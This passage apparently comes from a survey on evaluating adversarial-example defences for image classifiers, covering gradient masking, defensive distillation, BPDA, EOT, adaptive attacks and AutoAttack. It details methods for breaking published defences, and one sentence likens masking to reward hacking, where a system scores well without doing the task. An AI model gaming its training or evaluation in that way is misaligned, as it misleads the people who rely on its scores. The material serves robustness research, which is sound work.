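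*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) reports "almost perfect accuracy" across several attacks without training on any of them. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) measures how unstable the classifier's answer becomes when parts of the image are covered, and rejects the image if the instability exceeds a threshold. An attacker can easily include a single number with a threshold in the search for adversarial examples, so the detector's performance against such an attacker matters most.

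*USAD* (2026) includes such a test, in which the attacker has full access to both classifier and detector and uses PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the detection statistic. By contrast, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), on medical images, argues that its detector resists adaptive attacks because it is hard to create an adversarial example that survives added noise. Carlini and Wagner faced a similar obstacle with dropout and overcame it by searching for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once.

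*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes earlier detectors as heuristic and routinely bypassed, and claims the first theoretical guarantee that adversarial perturbations always leave an inconsistency. If the guarantee covers every perturbation up to ε and the detector rejects few ordinary images, Tramèr's construction yields a classifier that is just as robust at ε/2. If that classifier would be far more robust than the best adversarially trained classifier at the same distance, the assumptions behind the guarantee need checking first, especially whether they hold for real images and for an attacker who knows the detector.

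## Checking whether a defence only hides its gradients

PGD can fail on a network because there are no adversarial examples within the budget, or because the gradient doesn't lead to them. The evaluator reports the same high robust accuracy either way. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named the second case gradient masking, and includes defensive distillation among the defences that an attacker can evade without useful gradients.

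### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues started from the premise that large gradients make a network vulnerable, because a small perturbation can then change the output enough to change the answer. They therefore aimed to train networks with small gradients.

Their method uses the softmax, the last step of most classifiers. The layer before it produces one number zᵢ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

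$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}.$$

The temperature T is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. For a badly written 7, these might be 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, with the recorded probabilities as labels.
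4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

The derivative of Fᵢ with respect to a pixel contains the factor 1/T, so a higher temperature T gives smaller gradients if the logits stay the same. Papernot and colleagues expected the network to keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed more formal analysis.

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" reports tests against an attack that makes large changes to at most 112 input values to reach a chosen class. Distillation at a temperature of 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients also shrank as intended: the mean gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network.

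With hindsight, that last measurement was a warning, because the researchers used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero.

### How the gradients became zero

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) traced the effect to the change in temperature between training and testing. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confident probabilities. On MNIST, the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. At test time, the softmax no longer divides the logits by 100.

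Suppose that a distilled network has three classes and gives an image of class A the logits 500, 100 and 0.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 100 | 0.9756 | 0.0179 | 0.0066 |
| Probability at T = 1 | almost exactly 1 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | about 10⁻²¹⁷ |
| The same in 32-bit arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. At T = 1, its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is that class's probability minus 1, and its derivative with respect to any other class's logit is that other class's probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probabilities round to 1 for class A, the correct class, and 0 for the other two, so all three derivatives are 0. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so it never leaves its starting point if the gradient there is zero.

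Multiplying all the logits by 100 makes an image no safer, because it does not move the boundary between two classes, which lies where their logits are equal. The probabilities become flat around typical images and 100 times steeper at the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by dividing the logits by the training temperature during the attack:

$$\hat F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x)/T),$$

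where Z(x) is the list of logits. In the example, this brings back the probabilities in the table's second row, and the derivatives become proportional to −0.0244, 0.0179 and 0.0066. The largest logit is still the largest after the division, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

With this change and two smaller ones to how it selects pixels, the original attack reached the chosen class for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner admit this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they tuned the attack to distilled networks.

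*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) tested defensive distillation at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example found by a stronger attack. This attack always succeeded on both datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that distillation added almost no value, which is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation raised the average ℓ2 distance for a targeted attack from 0.33 to 0.60.

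Carlini and Wagner also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples that an ordinary network got wrong with high confidence, and nearly all of these transferred to the distilled one. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the division by T, and this result remained unexplained.

The premise behind distillation is partly right. If the gradient is small everywhere within the budget, the output cannot change much there. But Papernot and colleagues measured the gradient only at the test images, and their method made it small only around such points. The method therefore did not remove the cause of adversarial examples, and the evaluation did not detect this.

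### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the defence's design makes masking unavoidable. They describe three kinds and a way to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They arise when a defence contains a step without a useful derivative, or a calculation that is numerically unstable. Rounding every pixel to one of a few levels, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output (the forward pass), but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient (the backward pass). If the defence applies a function g to the image before the classifier f, and g(x) is close to x, the attacker can simply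 pretend that g does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

If g rounds a pixel from 0.43 to 0.4, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.4 and uses it to move the pixel from 0.43. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. The real defence has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack on thermometer encoding was many times less effective, and the attack on PixelDefend did not work.

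An attacker with enough memory can sometimes compute exact gradients instead of approximating them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) does this for purification defences that earlier evaluators had attacked with BPDA because of memory limits.

Stochastic gradients occur in defences that use new random numbers each time they run. The gradient from one run then describes only that run. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) follows the average instead:

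$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)),$$

where t is a random transformation and 𝒯 is the distribution it comes from. At each step the attacker averages the gradients from a sample of transformations. Suppose that the average gradient for one pixel is 0.1, and that single draws vary around it normally with a standard deviation of 0.5. One draw has the correct sign only 58% of the time. The mean of 10 draws has it 74% of the time, and the mean of 100 draws 98%.

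Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop and feed each result into the next round. The gradient is a product with one factor per round. Over 200 rounds, it shrinks to less than a billionth of its size if each factor is 0.9, and grows about 190 million times if each is 1.1.

In this case the attacker can use a change of variables. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop, g, leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z. This search needs only the gradient of f(h(z)), which does not involve the loop.

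For example, suppose g moves any point in the plane to the unit circle in many small steps. The function h(z) = (cos z, sin z) produces only points that are already on the circle, so the attacker can vary the angle z and ignore g. The defences of this kind in the 2018 study are PixelDefend and Defense-GAN.

### The defences from the 2018 conference

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques on the nine defences they studied from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. They broke the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, six completely and one partly. The other two were adversarial training and a variant of it. The table lists the broken defences except PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Accuracies are for each defence's own perturbation budget unless the table gives a different one.

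| Defence | Gradients | Claimed | After the new attack | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% | Premise or removal; evaluation |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% | The same |
| Input transformations | Shattered and stochastic | Over 60% | 0% | Removal; evaluation |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% | Premise; evaluation |
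| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | Robust to a one-step attack | 0% | Premise; evaluation |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | Designers' own attack never succeeded | 2% at ε = 0.015 | Premise; evaluation |

The attack on thermometer encoding is a good example of BPDA. Athalye and colleagues define bit k of an l-level code as 1 if the pixel value is greater than k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 is greater than 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, but not 0.7, so its code is 1111110000. (The designers' own paper swaps the ones and zeros and writes 0000001111.) To change this code, an attacker has to lower the pixel to 0.6 or raise it above 0.7, and both changes exceed a budget of 0.031. But a pixel at 0.68 needs to rise by only a little more than 0.02. If pixel values are evenly spread, more than half of them are within 0.031 of a boundary, so the attacker can still flip many bits.

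The stand-in for bit k is

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1).$$

For 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding every value up returns the code 1111110000. (The paper prints the function for rounding down, which would give ten zeros.) A small change in the pixel changes the first six values by the same amount and leaves the last four at zero, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the loss gradients for the first six bits. This gradient is only a rough guide, but attacking with it cut accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015, half the defence's perturbation budget.

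When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they trained the network on their own weaker attack, and it did not learn to resist a stronger one. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding made the defence worse. The encoding alone left the network as vulnerable as an ordinary one. The experiment doesn't show whether the network was still linear enough to attack or whether linearity was not the cause of the vulnerability.

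Guo and colleagues tried to remove adversarial perturbations from ImageNet pictures with five transformations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. These transformations can remove perturbations that an attacker made without accounting for them. Athalye and colleagues made perturbations that survive them, using EOT for cropping, BPDA for brightness levels and JPEG, and both for the last two. Every targeted attack on the strongest version succeeded within the smallest limit on perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered. Guo and colleagues had also tried white-box attacks, and attributed the attacks' failure largely to the attacker not having access to the random values.

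The designers of random resizing had attacked only a few fixed combinations of size and padding at once, and called an attack on many more "computationally impossible". The defence has 32 possible sizes and several positions for each, which makes 12,528 combinations, but EOT needs only a sample of them at each step. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the network ten times out of ten, and their attack still succeeded every time. The premise that unpredictability protects the network is wrong here, because one perturbation works for nearly all the combinations.

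Stochastic activation pruning switches off units inside the network at random, with probabilities that depend on how active they are. Its designers tested it with a single step along the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten draws at each one. They also had to fix the gradient computation, because dividing by numbers close to zero produced huge values. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10% when an attack counted only if it succeeded ten times out of ten.

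Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how the distances from an input to its neighbours are spread. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours, then

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\Big)^{-1}.$$

When local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is calculated from two neighbours, it is 2.9 if one is half as far away as the other, and 19 if the nearer one is 90% as far away. Ma and colleagues found higher values for adversarial examples than for ordinary images, and trained a detector on this difference. They told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence, but their paper reported that an attack designed to lower LID as well as fool the classifier never succeeded.

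That attack failed because its gradient was based on the distances to an image's current neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image. Athalye and colleagues instead ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of these as ordinary images, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The premise that adversarial examples have high LID therefore failed too, because high LID was a property of particular attacks.

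### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. None of them can occur if the gradient attack works properly, because a stronger attacker can always achieve whatever a weaker attack achieves.

1. A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack could take the one-step result as its first candidate and replace it only with something better.
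2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack. The designers of thermometer encoding reported such a result themselves: images made on another network cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%.
3. An attack without a budget leaves some images correctly classified. The attacker could turn every image plain grey. The network would then give them all the same label, which is right for only 10% of them if there are ten equally common classes. Pasting in a picture from another class would deal with the rest.
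4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none. The search in question tries 100,000 or more random points within the budget. A gradient attack could start from each of these points and stop if the point already fools the network.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate. Every change allowed at ε = 0.03 is also allowed at ε = 0.06, so success cannot fall, and a much larger budget should raise it a lot.

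In a conference talk on the study, Athalye and colleagues recommended plotting accuracy against perturbation size, which makes the third and fifth signs visible on one graph. They also advised running gradient descent for more than 100 steps, and perhaps more than 1,000. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds a comparison with attacks transferred from a similar network. It applies such checks to networks trained with differential privacy, a method for protecting individual training records, because masking can occur unintentionally.

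A warning sign shows that the attack is poor, perhaps only because of a badly chosen step size, and does not by itself break the defence. The absence of warning signs is even weaker evidence, and Athalye and colleagues say that their list may not cover every case of masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies some of these checks to a new defence. The defence's robust accuracy fell as PGD went from 1 to 200 steps and as the perturbation budget grew from 2/255 to 64/255.

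Replacing attacks with a robustness score does not necessarily help. The CLEVER score estimates how large a perturbation must be to fool a network, and is meant to avoid depending on any one attack. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that a staircase function, much like the rounding step above, can make CLEVER overestimate this size.

### A defence that looked unmasked

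A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" was harder to dismiss. It gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and attaches a classifier to each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores, and takes the third-highest result for each class.

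The designers had run AutoAttack and reported high but believable accuracy. They also ran an attack that started from a blank image and had no limit on the size of the perturbation. It produced pictures with visible features of the target class, which suggested that the gradients were useful and that the network relied on the same features people do.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking. Their plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the defence's random values constant. They also rebuilt the network's last layer to guarantee that every input had an adversarial example nearby, but the designers' evaluation found it only 60% of the time.

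Their attack adds one technique at a time. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

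(An earlier version of the evaluation gave wrong results because a bug allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. These are the corrected figures.)

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps averaged out some of the randomness. Removing CrossMax from the copy under attack caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. The images made on this copy also fooled the real defence, so CrossMax had been hiding adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robust networks have interpretable gradients, but that such gradients don't guarantee robustness.

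### Masking in current research

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, still finds no single procedure that covers gradient masking in deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems. It cites Li and colleagues, who attribute some of the overestimated robustness of TRADES, a form of adversarial training, to masking that certain training settings produce. Such masking can arise without the designers intending it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) mentions a comparison with reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the task. A network can likewise score well against the attack used in training by making the gradients useless to that attack.

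Some recent checks for masking cover only part of the problem. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) studies spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. Some of these networks withstood attacks surprisingly well without any defence, which the paper attributes to gradients with many zero entries. That explanation is close to the premise of defensive distillation. The researchers measured the gradients' size to rule out masking, but a gradient of normal size can still point in the wrong direction.

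*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) examines a gap between the effects of FGSM and ten-step PGD on a model that controls robots. Averaging the gradient over two slightly shifted and brightened copies of each image narrowed the gap to at most four percentage points on three of four sets of tasks, and the paper concludes that gradient masking is not the explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because averaging corrects for random gradients but provides little evidence about shattered or vanishing ones.

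Misleading gradients can also be the stated purpose of a defence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) protects against an attacker who sees only the model's output scores and estimates gradients from them. The defence shifts these estimates in a consistent wrong direction, which averaging cannot remove. It withstood EOT and another adaptive attack better than two earlier defences did. Hiding the gradients is legitimate here because the threat model already denies the attacker access to them. But the claimed protection does not extend to a white-box attacker, and an attacker who trains a substitute network would not need the estimates.

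Research on privacy has had the same problem. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face-recognition network tries to reconstruct recognisable faces of the people in its training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) examined defences that researchers often test with one fixed attack, in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They left the networks unchanged, replaced the attack's loss and multiplied its learning rate by ten.

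One of the new losses avoids the vanishing gradients that stopped attacks on distilled networks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the target person's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that person, so it approaches 0 as p approaches 1. The new loss gives the target a weight of 1.05 − 0.05/C, where C is the number of people the network can recognise. The gradient is then p minus this weight, which is still close to −0.05 when p is almost 1.

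The table shows leakage for two defences and an undefended network of the same design. Leakage is the share of reconstructed faces that an independent classifier assigns to the right person.

| Dataset | Network | Fixed attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| FaceScrub | Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| FaceScrub | NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | Undefended | 45.9% | 69.5% |
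| CelebA | Trap-MID | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| CelebA | NegLS | 34.0% | 35.9% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that fixed attacks had made such defences look much more private than they are. The undefended networks also leaked more under the new attacks, so a fair test compares defended and undefended networks under the strongest attack on each. On FaceScrub, Trap-MID's advantage shrank from 42 percentage points to 10, and NegLS's from 72 to 28. But on CelebA, Trap-MID kept its advantage and NegLS's grew from 12 points to 34. Either NegLS protects faces better on that dataset, or no one has yet found an attack that suits it there.

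## Building an attack for the defence and testing the attack

Signs of masked gradients show that an attack is failing, but researchers still have to build one that works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry did this for the thirteen defences they broke in 2020. For their own adaptive attacks, the defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new defence. The four researchers suspected that this was partly because earlier re-evaluations usually presented only the final, successful attack and not how it was developed.

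They chose the thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences so that each illustrated a different idea, and they reported on all of them. The attacks needed no new techniques. Every group of designers agreed that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

### Deciding what to attack

The researchers began by reading each paper and its code for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable. They then built an attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when the simple version failed, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack fails. Their advice comes down to four rules:

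1. Attack the whole defence, including any step that processes the image first, if its gradient can be computed or approximated.
2. If the defence has many parts, find the one that decides the outcome and aim at that.
3. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets better.
4. Run the attack until more steps and more restarts no longer help.

The second rule worked well against a generative classifier, which estimates how plausibly each class could have produced the image. For every class, it runs three networks on ten random draws and combines four scores. PGD against the combined result did not bring accuracy to zero even at very large budgets. The researchers compared the four scores and found that only one differed much between classes. They then attacked that score alone, using 100 random draws instead of ten, and cut accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

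They also noticed that the classifier misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, depending on the random draws. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits the same image 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one error.

The third rule matters because an attack can maximise its loss and still fail. Suppose three networks vote on whether an image shows a cat or a dog, and the attacker maximises their average probability for the wrong answer. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45 average 0.6, but two of the three networks still vote for the right answer. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 average 0.4, yet the wrong answer wins the vote. The researchers call a loss consistent if it does not have this problem.

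An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR, one of the thirteen defences, takes a vote among three networks, two of which store their numbers with very low precision. The researchers attacked the average of the three networks' outputs, although they knew this loss was inconsistent, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

### k-winners-take-all

This defence replaces the ReLU units in a network with a function that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. For example, if a layer has the values 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and k = 2, the function returns 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.51, the function returns 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0, so the next layer receives a very different input. The designers wanted these jumps to deprive attackers of useful gradients. Their premise was that an attacker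 without useful gradients cannot find small adversarial examples.

They tested the defence with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they reported 13.1% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

They had not tried black-box attacks that query the defended network itself. A separately trained copy is a poor substitute because two networks of the same design can differ greatly internally if they are trained from different random starting weights.

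The re-evaluation began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A plot of the network's scores near an image showed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. This happened because the gradient gives the slope of one flat stretch and misses the jumps, which cause most of the change in the scores.

An attacker can get around this by measuring the slope over a longer distance. A staircase that rises by 1 every 0.01 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. But its heights 0.03 to the left and 0.03 to the right of a point differ by 6 over a distance of 0.06, which gives the correct average slope of 100. The researchers similarly estimated an average slope at each of 100 steps, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. (In the text they propose differences between outputs, as in the staircase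 example, but the printed formula averages gradients.) Accuracy fell to 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training.

This attack needs about two million evaluations of the network per image, which the designers' threat model did not rule out. The result also means that the new function made adversarial training less effective, since adversarial training alone keeps about 50% accuracy at this perturbation budget.

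### Ensemble diversity

The second defence combines the predictions of several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong answers. For a picture of a cat, one network might rank "dog" second while another ranks "truck" second. To measure the disagreement, the designers remove the leading class from each network's list of probabilities, treat each list as a vector scaled to length 1, and compute the volume the vectors span. With two networks, this is the area of a parallelogram, which is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if they point the same way. Training rewards a large volume. The premise is that one small perturbation is less likely to fool networks that disagree in this way.

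This design does not interfere with gradients, so ordinary attacks should work. The designers used several and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. But three of their attacks were close variants of PGD that took only ten steps of size ε/10.

With those settings, a pixel can move by at most ε in total, so an attack that starts at the original image can only just reach the edge of the budget. PGD starts at a random point, and a pixel that starts ε below its original value can at best return to it. This probably explains an odd result in the designers' paper, where a variant that starts at the original image often did better than PGD.

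The re-evaluators kept the designers' code and trained networks, and improved the attack one change at a time.

| Attack, with each change added to the ones above | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A second kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| The second attack repeated | 0% |

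The second kind of attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. It can succeed where PGD gets stuck because it approaches the boundary from the misclassified side.

In this case, the designers' attack had not converged. Taking larger steps was enough to remove almost half of the claimed robustness, without any insight into the defence.

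### A detector that adds noise

The third defence, from a paper called *The Odds are Odd*, rests on the premise that noise changes the network's answer more easily for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. Let y be the class the network predicts for an image x, i any other class, and z the logits. The detector computes

$$\big(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\big],$$

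where δ is random noise. This is the predicted class's lead over class i, minus its average lead after adding noise. If the result exceeds a threshold for any class, the detector rejects the image.

Suppose an ordinary picture of a dog has a lead of 10, which noise reduces to 9. The drop is 1, and the detector accepts the picture. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, so it might produce an image with a lead of 40 that falls to 25 under noise, a drop of 15. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops just past the boundary, perhaps with a lead of 0.1. Noise pushes such an image back across the boundary, so its average lead might be −4, a drop of 4.1. The detector can catch both kinds of adversarial example, but for different reasons.

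The designers knew that randomness can mislead an attack, so they combined PGD with EOT. The combination makes the wrong answer more stable under noise, but PGD still gives that answer an unusually large lead. The attack rarely succeeded, and they reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

A successful attack has to produce an image whose lead is ordinary both with and without noise. The re-evaluators therefore took a real picture x_t from another class and changed x′ to minimise

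$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

If x′ has the same logits as a real image of a dog, it also has the same lead. This attack always fooled the classifier, but the detector caught 17% of the images. When the re-evaluators applied EOT to this loss, the detector caught 0%, which is lower than the share of ordinary images it rejects by mistake.

EOT helped in the end, but only with the right loss. The attack may be limited against adversarially trained networks, which make it hard to match the logits of an image from another class. The researchers leave open how well the detector would work with such a network.

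### What other designers' attacks missed

The table gives five more of the thirteen. The figures for the first three are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Before | After | What the earlier attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes: each of several networks predicts one bit of a code for the class | 57% | Under 5% | Extra logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable |
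| A new training loss that pulls each class towards a fixed target point | 24% | Under 0.5% | The attack used the usual loss instead of the distance to the target points |
| Mixup inference: mixes the input with other images and averages the answers | About 57% | 43.9%, against 42.5% without the defence | The attack averaged several failed perturbations instead of averaging gradients |
| Compressing handwritten digits with a Fourier transform | Over 75% with 55 changed pixels | Median of 14.8 changed pixels to fool it, about the same as without the defence | The attack ignored the compression |
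| Comparing a speech transcript with the transcript of the recording's first part | Attack sometimes failed even without a budget | Always succeeds, with a median change of 46 sound levels against 41 without the defence | Unknown, since the designers did not release their attack |

The designers of the error-correcting codes had plotted accuracy against budget, as evaluators recommend, but they misread the plot. Accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture grey. They took the curve's sharp initial fall as evidence against gradient masking.

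### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Several of these failures came from badly chosen settings, which software can partly avoid. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
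- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs, so that it searches widely at first and more locally later. It starts with a step size of 2ε, which lets it cross the whole permitted range in one step. With 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed in that time. After halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

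The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids the vanishing gradients that stopped attacks on distilled networks. In its simpler, untargeted form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where z_{π₁} and z_{π₃} are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits 500, 100 and 0, with the first class correct, it equals −400/500 = −0.8. Dividing all the logits by 100 gives −4/5, which is the same. A network therefore cannot make this loss flat by inflating its logits.

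Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend it as a "minimal test" for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public benchmark, runs AutoAttack automatically on submitted models.

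A fixed set of attacks, like any single attack, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) measured how loose that bound can be. They ran both forms of Auto-PGD on defences that others had broken, and compared the results with those of attacks they had corrected for each defence.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
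|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |

Auto-PGD solved the cases where only the step size or the loss was wrong. It did much worse where the attack had to average over randomness or approximate a missing gradient. Pintor and colleagues used 100 images per defence and only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full set might have done better. But even the full set greatly overestimated the robustness of the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence.

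As a partial safeguard, RobustBench flags a result as potentially flawed if Square Attack, a black-box attack, finds lower robust accuracy than the gradient attacks do, since this suggests gradient masking. But Pintor and colleagues point out that a black-box attack isn't guaranteed to be strong enough to reveal the problem.

### Planting adversarial examples for the attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test whether an attack is too weak by changing the network so that adversarial examples certainly exist. For each test image, their method works as follows:

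1. Generate random variants of the image, some well inside the budget ε and at least one exactly at distance ε.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the inner variants from those at distance ε. The original image counts as an inner variant.
3. Check that the new layer separates them perfectly, and skip the image if it does not. Each variant at distance ε is now a known adversarial example for the original image.
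4. Run the defence's own attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any adversarial example.

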